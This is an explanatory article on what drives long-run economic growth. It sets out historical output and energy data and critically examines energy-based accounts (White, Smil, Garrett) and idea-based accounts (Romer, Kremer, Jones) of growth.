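# What drives long-run technological and economic growth: energy, ideas, institutions and intelligence

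## What has to be explained, and the terms used to explain it

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of the goods and services people produce. Economists measure it worldwide with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP rises when there are more people, when each person produces more, or both. Researchers who study long-run growth ask why GWP rose so slowly for thousands of years and then so fast. Their explanations all involve better technology, but they disagree about what drives technological progress.

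### The record

Most estimates put world population in 10,000 BCE, roughly when farming began, at around 4 million. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison 2003) gives 231 million for the year 1, which implies growth of about 0.04% a year and a doubling roughly every 1,700 years. The economist Angus Maddison spent decades reconstructing the output of past economies, and most long-run series still build on his work. The yearly growth rates below are his, and the doubling times are calculated from his totals.

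| Period | Population | Output per person | GWP | Years for GWP to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | about 5,400 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 460 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 215 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40% | 0.54% | 0.93% | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80% | 1.30% | 2.11% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 0.88% | 1.82% | 38 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93% | 2.92% | 4.90% | 14 |
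| 1973–2001 | 1.62% | 1.41% | 3.05% | 23 |

Output per person was $445 in the year 1, $667 in 1820 and $6,049 in 2001, measured in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an update from the University of Groningen, puts the increase between 1820 and 2020 at 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold.

Economic growth has sped up over millennia. Using a series that starts in 10,000 BCE, Davidson (2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*) found that growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred. Yet in the United States, which economists usually treat as the technological frontier, output per person has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years. A good theory has to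 explain both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness.

Energy use took off too. Historians count primary energy, meaning energy as people take it from nature, before losses in conversion. Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, counts food, firewood and fodder for working animals as well as sources such as coal and oil. Food, firewood and fodder made up nearly the whole supply before coal. The Globalist's *The History of Energy Since 10,000 B.C.* reports that energy use rose about fivefold in the nineteenth century and sixteenfold in the twentieth, or about eightyfold in total. It also reports that people used about 1.5 times as much energy in the twentieth century as in the hundred centuries between the first farms and 1900. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* reports a much smaller rise over the two centuries, 4.5-fold per person, or less than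 thirtyfold in total because the population grew sixfold. The gap probably comes from firewood and fodder, since leaving much of them out makes the starting figure too low. Data for recent decades are better. Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) shows that energy demand grew sixfold in 75 years while the world economy grew fourteenfold, so output per unit of energy more than doubled.

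The early figures are very rough. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared six datasets and found that very few of the series are independent, because most authors had adjusted older guesses. The estimates' agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, remarked that it would not matter which authority on ancient population he chose because nearly all of them came out close together. McEvedy and Jones, whose 1978 atlas many later series draw on, estimated the population before 10,000 BCE partly from the density of modern gorilla populations. Newberry's preferred source is HYDE, a Dutch database of historical land use and population. Its compilers allow an error of 10% either way for 1800, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE, so an estimate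 of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE could mean anything from 200,000 to nearly 8 million. The population series in *Population* (2026), from the widely used online statistics publisher Our World in Data, switches source at 1800 and again at 1950, which may create false jumps at those dates.

Income figures are even less reliable. De Long estimated ancient incomes by applying the relationship between population growth and output per person in Maddison's modern data to ancient population estimates. In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper he describes the results as "largely-Malthusian", so a theory of early incomes is built into them. Maddison's table also relies on assumptions. For the year 1 it gives exactly 400 dollars a head for eastern Europe, Latin America and Japan, and exactly 450 for China and India, though nobody measured these incomes. New goods add to the problem, because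 no price index can measure what an antibiotic would have been worth in 1700. To allow for new goods, one of De Long's three series simply multiplies all incomes since 1800 by four.

A fourteenfold rise since 1820 is too large for errors of this size to explain, but they can obscure the details of growth before 1500. Scholars therefore still disagree about whether growth sped up smoothly or in separate steps.

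### The Malthusian economy

The standard account of the long period of flat incomes goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who wrote on population from 1798. Land is fixed, so each extra farmhand adds less to the harvest than the one before. Births outnumber deaths when income is above a certain level, and the reverse holds below it. Suppose a village adopts a better plough. The harvest grows, and for a while everyone eats better. More children survive, and as the population grows each family farms a smaller plot, until income per person falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. In such an economy, birth and death rates determine long-run income per person, and technology determines only how many people live at that income.

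The same mechanism worked in reverse after the Black Death. According to Our World in Data, England's population fell from 8 million before the plague to 4.3 million in 1351, and incomes rose by around a third within a few years because fewer people were working the same land.

On Maddison's figures, gross world product grew almost sixfold between 1000 and 1820, while population grew almost fourfold and output per person by about half. In proportional terms, population growth accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase. Newberry notes that population growth has two turning points, at the start of farming and at the industrial revolution, while income per person has only the second. This fits Malthus's theory, which implies that farming should have raised population but not income per person. It is poor evidence for the theory, though, because Newberry relies on De Long's income series.

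Scholars disagree about how strictly the Malthusian theory held. In 1981 the historians Wrigley and Schofield concluded that in England before 1800 faster population growth meant lower living standards. They relied on a wage index for builders in southern England that fell by 60% between 1500 and 1800. Maddison objects that builders were only about 5% of the workforce in 1700, while 56% worked in farming, and most farm workers grew and ate the goods whose prices were rising. He also cites the historian Jan de Vries, who studied household inventories of people who had died in England, the Netherlands and colonial America. De Vries found that each generation from the mid-seventeenth century to the late eighteenth left more and better possessions. Maddison estimates that output per person in Britain rose from 714 dollars in 1500 to 1,706 in 1820, while China's stayed at 600 and India's slipped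 from 550 to 533. The Malthusian theory describes most of the world before 1820 fairly well, but it describes north-western Europe poorly.

It ended in two stages. From about 1820 output grew faster than population, so incomes rose even though families were still large. Then, in the demographic transition, richer parents chose to have fewer children, and more output no longer led to more people. Davidson dates this transition to around 1880 in the leading economies. In western Europe between 1973 and 2001, population grew by 0.32% a year and output per person by 1.88%. The change came much later elsewhere, and Latin America's population was still growing by 2.73% a year between 1950 and 1973.

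### Proximate and deeper causes

A farm's harvest might double because the farmer bought a tractor. The tractor is a proximate cause, meaning one that enters directly into production. Capital (machines, buildings, tools), labour, energy and technology are all proximate causes. Deeper causes are incentives, beliefs and the conditions that shape both, and they explain why this farmer bought a tractor when a farmer across the border did not. Perhaps her title to the land was secure and a bank would lend against it, or hired hands had become expensive, or her neighbours admired people who tried new methods.

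The two kinds of cause sometimes overlap. Population, for example, is a proximate cause when it supplies workers and a deeper one when it supplies inventors. Economists make a similar distinction between what a model explains and what its builder takes as given. Davidson found that most of the papers that project GWP to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate. In those models, output per person grows in the long run at the same rate as technology, so they assume what a theory of growth has to explain.

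### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among the proximate causes. It starts from a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The most common one, which Goff, in *Energy and Economic Growth*, sets out in the version that descends from Robert Solow and Trevor Swan's work of 1956, is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is whatever else affects output. The exponents add up to one, so returns to scale are constant, and doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The formula implies that output growth equals the growth of A, plus α times the growth of capital, plus (1 − α) times the growth of labour.

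Suppose an economy's output grows by 3% a year, its capital by 4% and its labour by 1%, and owners of capital receive 30% of all income. That 30% is capital's factor share, the fraction of total income paid to one input. If markets are competitive, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, so capital's factor share can stand in for α. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, a total of 1.9. The remaining 1.1 points are the Solow residual, or growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

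That 1.1 is what remains after counting capital and labour, so besides technology it includes better schooling, measurement errors and any input left out of the accounts. Goff observes that this residual is often quite large, which is why economists look for further inputs such as energy. The weights can also be misleading. If an input contributes far more than it earns, as some economists believe energy does, its factor share understates its importance.

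The method also doesn't trace growth to its underlying causes. Part of the capital in the example may exist only because better technology made it worth building, but the method still attributes the resulting growth to capital. Yet capital cannot keep growth going by itself. Davidson gives the example of a factory that keeps adding machines for the same number of workers. Eventually every worker has their hands full, and another machine adds very little.

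### How easily one input replaces another

How quickly those extra machines lose their value depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. This is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If gardeners' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of power tools, and landowners respond by using 5% more tools per gardener, σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

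The CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, has σ as an adjustable setting:

Y = A · [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two inputs. Three values of σ are useful reference points, and a vegetable garden provides an example of each.

- **Perfect substitutes** (ρ = 1, σ infinite). The formula becomes a plain weighted sum. Compost from two different heaps works this way: when one heap runs out the gardener uses the other.
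- **Cobb-Douglas** (ρ approaching 0, σ = 1). The formula becomes the product of powers used above for growth accounting. Compost and land are roughly like this. More compost makes up for a smaller plot, though each extra barrowload helps less.
- **Fixed proportions** (ρ falling without limit, σ = 0). Output follows whichever input is scarcer. A second spade without a second gardener digs nothing.

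With equal weights, increasing one input alone a hundredfold multiplies output by about fifty in the first case and by ten in the second, and leaves output unchanged in the third.

When σ is below 1, output also has a ceiling. In that range ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, and output approaches A · (1 − a)^(1/ρ) · L. Only more labour or a higher A can raise that ceiling. Income shares depend on σ too. When σ is below 1 and capital becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so a growing share of income goes to the scarce input. When σ is above 1, the share of the plentiful input grows. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant.

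Five accounts of long-run growth differ on which parts of these formulas matter and what explains those parts. The energy account is that output grows as people capture more energy and turn more of it into useful work, meaning motion, heat or light that does a job. The ideas account is that a larger population finds more ideas, and everyone benefits because ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use them at once. Defenders of the institutions account reply that people invent and invest only where rules and beliefs make it worthwhile. The intelligence account is that if machines can do research, they can take over the role that growing populations once played, and growth can speed up again. The bottleneck account is that the slowest necessary input sets the pace of growth, however fast the others improve.

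## The energy account: growth as the capture of more energy

Every kind of production uses energy. A smith needs heat to shape iron, a ship needs wind or fuel, and a computer turns electricity into heat with each calculation. Defenders of the energy account conclude that the energy available to a society limits what it can do. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked hypothetical civilisations by the power they use.

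### White's law

In his 1943 article "Energy and the Evolution of Culture", the American anthropologist Leslie White proposed as a law of history that, other things being equal, culture evolves as people harness more energy per head each year or use it with more efficient tools (quoted in Sanderson 2003, *The Muse of History and the Science of Culture*). He later shortened this to E × T → C, where E is the energy harnessed per person, T is the efficiency of the tools and C is the degree of cultural development. If a farmer buys a second ox, E rises. If a better harness lets the first ox pull twice the load on the same feed, T doubles. By culture, White meant everything people learn from one another, including tools, laws and religions.

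White thought energy was more basic than anything else in a society. In *The Science of Culture* (1949), which Freitas quotes at length in *Xenology* (1979), a book about extraterrestrial life, White divided a culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social arrangements in the middle and philosophy on top. The upper layers could influence technology, but only technology could determine the character of the whole. He considered tools secondary to energy, and thought that having more energy led people to improve their tools.

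Coal lay under England for millions of years before people learned to burn it, which is a problem for the energy account because it suggests that knowledge came first. White's student Robert Carneiro answered this kind of objection in a passage that Sanderson quotes with approval. Carneiro agreed that ideas precede actions, but argued that ideas are themselves caused by earlier conditions. That is true, but earlier conditions include earlier ideas. The first builders of steam engines, for example, needed to know that the atmosphere has weight as well as have coal to burn.

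The law is also hard to test, because nobody has a unit for cultural development. Later versions of the energy account avoid this problem by trying to explain economic output instead.

### Sahlins's objection

White's main example was the start of farming. He estimated that hunter-gatherers had only the power of their own bodies, on average one-twentieth of a horsepower per person, or about 37 watts. He argued that domesticated plants and animals then greatly increased the energy each person controlled.

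White's former student Marshall Sahlins thought White had miscounted. In *The Original Affluent Society*, the first chapter of *Stone Age Economics* (1972), he pointed out that White had measured hunters' energy by the work of their muscles and farmers' energy by the plants and animals they raised. But hunters' muscles also ran on plants and animals, and early farmers also dug their fields with human muscle. Measured the same way for both groups, energy per person barely changed when farming began. Sahlins thought it stayed fairly constant until the industrial revolution. He granted that farming societies harness more energy in total because they feed more people.

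If energy per capita is constant, total energy grows only with population. Rescuing the law by counting total energy instead of energy per capita would then reduce it to the claim that culture advances as population grows. The ideas account makes the same prediction without referring to energy.

Better measurements partly support White. Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, compared 14 present-day hunter-gatherer societies with 22 that grow crops on a small scale. The growers produced an average of 7,520 kilocalories of food a day, against 3,061 for the hunter-gatherers, and worked about the same hours (4.1 a day against 4.5). On these averages, the growers got about three times as much food per hour, which contradicts Sahlins's suspicion that simple farming yields no more energy per unit of labour than foraging.

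Some foragers did at least as well as some farmers, though, and the difference in food per hour was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). Living farmers may also have better crops and tools than the first farmers had. And the figures measure what working adults produce, much of which goes to children and mothers. If farmers used their surplus to raise more children, as Malthus would have predicted, energy per worker could rise a good deal while energy per head hardly changed. Sahlins may therefore have been roughly right about the average person, even if he was wrong about the average day's work.

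### Smil's transitions

Sahlins was describing mechanical energy, but people also burn fuel. The Canadian scientist Vaclav Smil has written the best-known history of energy use. Eliason's reading notes, *Energy and Civilization*, quote Smil's description of energy as "the only universal currency", because people must convert some form of it to get anything done. Smil follows changes in fuels, from wood to coal to oil to natural gas, and in the bodies and machines that turn energy into motion.

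Early machines were weak. *Energy and Civilization* (Smil 2017) puts the power of a rough medieval waterwheel at a few hundred watts. A 300-watt wheel would match the power of about eight people, by White's figure. Good seventeenth-century wheels were ten times as powerful.

Firewood use gives a rough idea of energy use per person before coal. Strata of the World's *Book* (2018), a review of Smil's history, gives wood use of about 650 kilograms per person a year in Rome around 200 CE, 1,750 in medieval London, and 3,000 to 6,000 in nineteenth-century European cities. A kilogram of air-dried wood releases about 15 million joules when it burns, so Rome's 650 kilograms come to about 310 watts per person, averaged over the year. *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) gives the world's total primary energy use in 2009 as 16.1 trillion watts for about 6.8 billion people,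 or about 2,400 watts per person.

| Society | What the figure covers | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | Food, per working adult | 150 |
| Small-scale farmers | Food, per working adult | 360 |
| Rome, around 200 CE | Firewood | 310 |
| Medieval London | Firewood | 830 |
| European cities, 19th century | Firewood | 1,400–2,900 |
| World, 2009 | Primary energy | 2,400 |

The rows measure slightly different things, and city dwellers weren't typical. Still, Londoners burned nearly three times as much wood as Romans did, so energy use per person, counting fuel, was not constant before the industrial revolution.

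The last two rows show that some city dwellers in the nineteenth century used as much energy as the average person in 2009, although they were much poorer. This is partly because old stoves and engines wasted most of their fuel. Smil reports that early steam locomotives turned less than 5% of the energy in their coal into motion, early power stations turned less than 10% into electricity, and small coal stoves delivered less than 20% as heat. He therefore prefers to measure useful energy, which leaves out these losses.

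Whether economic output outgrew energy use in the twentieth century depends on how energy is measured. Fossil fuel extraction rose fourteenfold over the century. Smil (2002), in *Energy resources and uses*, estimates that everyday devices now get two or three times as much useful energy from a unit of fossil fuel as they did in 1900. Together these figures imply that useful energy from fossil fuels rose between 28 and 42 times. World output rose about eighteenfold on Maddison's growth rates, more than fuel extraction but less than useful energy. The fossil fuel figures slightly overstate the growth in total energy use, because fossil fuels also replaced wood and fodder.

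Smil does not go as far as White. His *World History and Energy* (2004) ends with a section on the limits of energetic determinism, the doctrine that energy decides the course of history. The historian E. A. Wrigley has made a strong case for the importance of coal in one country, England.

### Useful work as an input

The economist Robert Ayres and his colleague Benjamin Warr brought useful energy into growth accounting. They started with the energy that Americans had taken from fuels, food and fodder since 1900, and counted only the part that could in principle do work. They sorted this by use, such as heating, lighting, driving engines or feeding draught animals. They then multiplied each amount by the average efficiency of that use in each year and added up the results to get useful work. A hundred units of energy from coal burned in an early locomotive would have counted as less than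 five units of useful work.

They then used useful work as a third input beside capital and labour. In the growth-accounting example, output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, leaving a residual of 1.1 points. Suppose useful work grows by 5% a year and has an output elasticity of 0.2, meaning that 1% more useful work raises output by 0.2%. If the elasticities of capital and labour are 0.3 and 0.5, the three inputs account for 1.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.7 points of growth, and the residual falls to 0.3. But if the elasticity of useful work is only 0.05, and labour's is 0.65, the residual is 0.9. Most of the dispute is therefore about the elasticity of useful work.

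Economists usually infer the elasticity of output with respect to an input from that input's share of income, and energy's share is small. The German physicist Reiner Kümmel instead estimated elasticities by fitting a production function to the output of industrial countries. In his function, an extra machine adds less output when there is too little energy and labour to run it. He found that energy's elasticity was several times its income share, while labour's was well below its share. Ayres and Warr adapted his function, replacing energy with useful work. Many economists object that firms would buy much more energy if it were worth so much more than it costs.

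*A note on thermodynamics of the production processes* (2026) develops a related theory, in which energy from outside sources does work that people would otherwise do. Output can grow because firms add workers and outside energy in the same proportion, or because they use more outside energy per worker. Only the second makes workers more productive.

According to *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016), Ayres and Warr (2005) found that useful work could account for almost all American growth until the mid-1970s, leaving hardly any Solow residual. After that the fit got worse, as growth in useful work slowed much more than growth in output. The 2016 paper suggests that higher energy prices may have pushed technology in a direction that saved energy but raised productivity less, though it adds that many other things changed at the same time.

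The fit before the 1970s is impressive, but it doesn't show that energy caused the growth usually credited to technology. Useful work is energy multiplied by efficiency, much like White's E and T, and efficiency rises when engineers invent better engines and furnaces, which economists count as technology. Ayres and Warr include these inventions in an input, so the residual shrinks partly because some technology has been reclassified. Their result still suggests that the most important technology for American growth before the mid-1970s was the kind that converts energy.

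### Garrett's thermodynamic model

Timothy Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, goes further and leaves out capital and labour. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (Garrett, 2014) treats civilisation as a heat engine that burns fuel to keep people, goods and information moving, and grows when it takes in more energy than it needs to maintain itself. He compares it to an adult human body, which uses most of its food to stay alive and very little to gain weight.

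He connects this to economics by defining wealth, C, as the sum of all the output the world has ever produced, adjusted for inflation. He then proposes that the rate of primary energy use, a, is proportional to it:

a = λ · C

Here λ is the ratio of energy use to wealth, and the important claim is that it doesn't change. According to *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth*, wealth was 2,290 trillion dollars and energy use was 16.1 trillion watts in 2009, which makes λ about 7 thousandths of a watt per dollar. *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012) reports that from 1970 to 2009 energy use and wealth both rose by about 120%, while annual output rose by 230%, and that λ varied by only 3%. Garrett (2016) puts the variation at 1% in the second part of *Long-run evolution of the global economy*.

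The model is consistent with the fact that output per unit of energy has more than doubled since the mid-twentieth century, because energy use follows accumulated output, which has grown more slowly than annual output. The model also implies that, if λ is fixed, getting more output from each unit of energy makes energy use grow faster, because it makes wealth grow faster.

Garrett turned the model into a forecast. He calls Y/C, annual output divided by wealth, the rate of return, η. The growth rate of output is then η plus the growth rate of η itself. He argues from the physics of growing systems that a larger civilisation gains less from each addition to it, and that new energy reserves, longer-lasting materials and cheaper extraction work in the opposite direction. This gives

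growth rate of η = η_tech − 2η

where η_tech is the combined rate of those improvements. In the 1950s η averaged 0.9% a year and grew by 3.3% a year, so η_tech was 3.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.1%. He kept that number fixed, started the model in 1960 and ran it forward fifty years. It gave output growth of 2.8% a year for 2000–2010, when the actual rate was 2.6%, and growth in energy use of 2.3%, when the actual rate was 2.4%. Extrapolating the 1950s would have given 4.0% and 1.0%. He scores his hindcasts at 91% for output and 96% for energy, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than the extrapolation.

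That is a good result for such a simple model, but the extrapolation is a weak benchmark because the 1950s were part of the fastest boom on record. Someone in 1960 who expected output growth to return to its 1870–1913 rate of 2.1% would have been off by only half a percentage point. Since there is only one world economy, Garrett has only one fifty-year run to compare with the facts.

Garrett's own estimates also don't support the assumption that η_tech is fixed. He used data on fuel reserves, raw materials and inflation to estimate the rate separately, and got 7.0% a year for 1950–1970, 0.8% for 1970–1990 and 1.4% for 1990–2010. The average is 3.5%, about a third below the 5.1% that the model needs. Garrett says he doesn't know whether the data or the theory is responsible for the mismatch. He suggests that the burst of discoveries before 1970 took decades to spread through the economy, so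 a constant rate may work as a kind of average.

In 2011 Cullenward and colleagues, and Scher and Koomey, published criticisms of Garrett's earlier work. Garrett rejects the charge that λ comes from a correlation. He says he observed that the ratio stayed the same while both quantities changed, and he compares λ to Planck's constant, which links the energy of a photon to its frequency. But physicists have confirmed Planck's constant in many independent experiments over a huge range of frequencies, while Garrett has one forty-year series in which both quantities roughly doubled. To the objection that human behaviour is too complicated for physical laws, he replies that climate scientists can forecast average temperatures a century ahead although nobody can forecast next month's weather. That is a reasonable defence of modelling the world as a whole, but it doesn't show that this ratio is a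 law.

Garrett's definition of wealth is also questionable, because it never subtracts what has worn out or been used up. Bread eaten in the year 1000 counts as much toward today's wealth as a power station of equal value. He argues that old production survives in the networks it helped to build, just as a house built decades ago still shelters its occupants.

The sum also depends on the early data, which are poor. If wealth rose by 120% from 1970 to 2009, about 1,040 of the 2,290 trillion dollars dated from before 1970. If the true figure for those earlier years were a fifth lower, λ would have fallen by about 12% over the period and would no longer look constant. This problem will shrink as recent production makes up more of the sum. *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020), which restates the theory with newer data, reports that the years from 1980 to 2017 account for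 60% of all the world's production to date.

Years when energy use falls are the hardest test of Garrett's formula. If energy use is proportional to accumulated output, then each year's output is proportional to that year's increase in energy use. The pandemic cut world energy use by about 4% in 2020, so the formula implies that output that year was negative. Output actually fell by only a few percent. Garrett can reply that his model applies over decades and not to short-term swings, but then forty years of data provide only a few independent tests of it.

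## The ideas account: growth as the result of more people thinking

Defenders of the ideas account start with the knowledge that lets people use coal, land or machines at all. They define an idea as any instruction for turning materials into something more useful, such as a blueprint, a recipe or a computer program. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of iron oxide, which people once used only as a pigment and later learned to put on plastic tape to record films.

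### Why ideas give increasing returns

A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but any number of farmers can rotate their crops in the same way. Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2018, illustrated the consequence with an example from the computer industry. Suppose a firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, and one factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 disks a year. If the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, it can make 200,000 a year without designing the disk again.

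If the engineers had worked for 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte disk that the same factories could make, two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. The firm would have tripled its output by doubling its design hours, factories and workers. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Because of it, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person.

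Under increasing returns, if competition pushed the price of a disk down to the cost of making one more, sales would cover the factory and the workers but not the engineers. Romer concluded that firms pay for research only when they can use patents or secrecy to stop rivals from copying at least part of the result, and so charge more than the cost of making one more unit. Other firms still get some of the benefit, so in his model firms do too little research.

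He also concluded that a large population is not enough. Growth in his model depends on human capital, meaning the skills people gain from education and training. Skills are rival, since a chemist can't work in two laboratories at once and teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first.

### Kremer's model and the separated regions

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined non-rival ideas with the Malthusian economy. He assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Technology, A, then improves at a rate proportional to population, P:

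growth rate of A = g · P

Here g is the inventiveness of the average person. With a fixed amount of land, output is A · P^α and income per person is A · P^(α−1). Malthus's mechanism keeps income per person constant, so each improvement in technology ends up feeding more people. If land's share of income, 1 − α, is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology allows population to grow by 3%. In general,

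growth rate of P = g/(1 − α) · P

so when population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer's population figures roughly fit the equation. The world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, growing by 0.0045% a year, and 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2% a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The fit is poor in some centuries, such as those of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and after 1960 the demographic transition slowed population growth.

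The equation doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster, because countries can use technology invented elsewhere. Kremer points out that this is why Belgium is rich. To test the theory, he needed societies that could not borrow from one another. He found them at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. A larger region would have started with more people, so it should have gained technology faster.

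| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Jared Diamond's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Discover article that Kremer used, describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest on record. The people of nearby Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial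 population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds count against pure luck, but not against other explanations, such as larger regions having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low, and Kremer's population figure for them is already at the low end of the estimates. To fit the Old World, he also needs population to grow by 3.35% a year for every billion people, about five times the rate in 1960. He reduces both problems by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The Tasmanian figure is also uncertain. In 1833 Henry Melville, a newspaper owner there, put the population before colonisation at 20,000, which would make the island about ten times as densely populated as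 the mainland. The comparison is good evidence that small, isolated groups invent less and can lose skills they once had, but much weaker evidence for Kremer's equation.

### Why lasting growth needs more and more researchers

Romer's equation for new ideas resembles Kremer's, with trained researchers in place of the whole population. It implies that a country that doubled its research staff would double its growth rate for good. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously while American growth had stayed steady. He proposed a different equation, which Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes as

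growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the rate of discovery, and less than 1 if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth that the same number of researchers can produce to an eighth of what it was. If λ is 1 and β is 0, the equation is Romer's.

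To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that technology grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well, and R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. The growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of whatever it applies to, so

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

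If output equals A^σ times the number of workers, output per person grows σ times as fast as A. This gives

growth rate of output per person = (λσ/β) × growth rate of R

Jones writes γ for λσ/β. In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population they come from, so output per person grows at γn, where n is the rate of population growth. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because research drives growth within the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

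Suppose λ and σ are 1 and β is 3, so γ is one-third. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, output per person grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers then stops growing, they still find new ideas, but growth in output per person falls to 0.5% a year after 33 years and 0.25% after a century.

If the government doubles the share of people who do research, growth jumps from 1% to 2%, but on Jones's calculation half of that increase disappears in about 14 years. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, leaving income per person about 26% higher than it would have been. If β were only 0.2, losing half the increase would take about 200 years, so the faster growth would seem permanent to people living through it.

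Jones thinks better researchers can't replace more researchers, because nobody can spend more than a lifetime in school. He also warns against applying the equation to single countries, since Luxembourg's growth doesn't depend only on its own researchers. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds to the model the possibility that old knowledge goes out of date. If existing knowledge also makes new ideas much harder to find, the economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation. Le Van and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility, not as a description of any real economy.

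### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Much of the theory depends on whether β is above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The result, called research productivity, would stay constant if β were zero. The number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives how many researchers the money could have paid for.

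Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. That rate stayed roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* puts crop yield growth at about 1.5% a year since 1960. ZME Science reports that research effort on these crops rose 3- to 25-fold, and also gives the drug figures in the table.

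| Field | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | TFP growth | up 23-fold | −5.1% |
| Computer chips, since 1971 | Growth in transistors per chip | up 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat, since 1960 | Growth in yields | up 3- to 25-fold | about −5% |
| New drugs, since the early 1970s | Number approved | up 6% a year | −3.5% |

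Research productivity for cancer and heart disease, measured in years of life saved, also fell by about 5% a year. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the listed companies that Bloom and colleagues studied. The 18-fold figure for chips depends on whose spending is counted. Other choices give figures from 8-fold to 352-fold, but research productivity falls under all of them. In Jones's equation, these results imply that β is about 0.2 for chips, 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and 3 for the American economy.

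In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object to the way the study counts ideas. They point out that the 18-fold fall in research productivity assumes that each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. They also object that Bloom and colleagues inconsistently measured medical progress in years and crop progress in percentages, although life expectancy and crop yields both rise by roughly a fixed amount each year.

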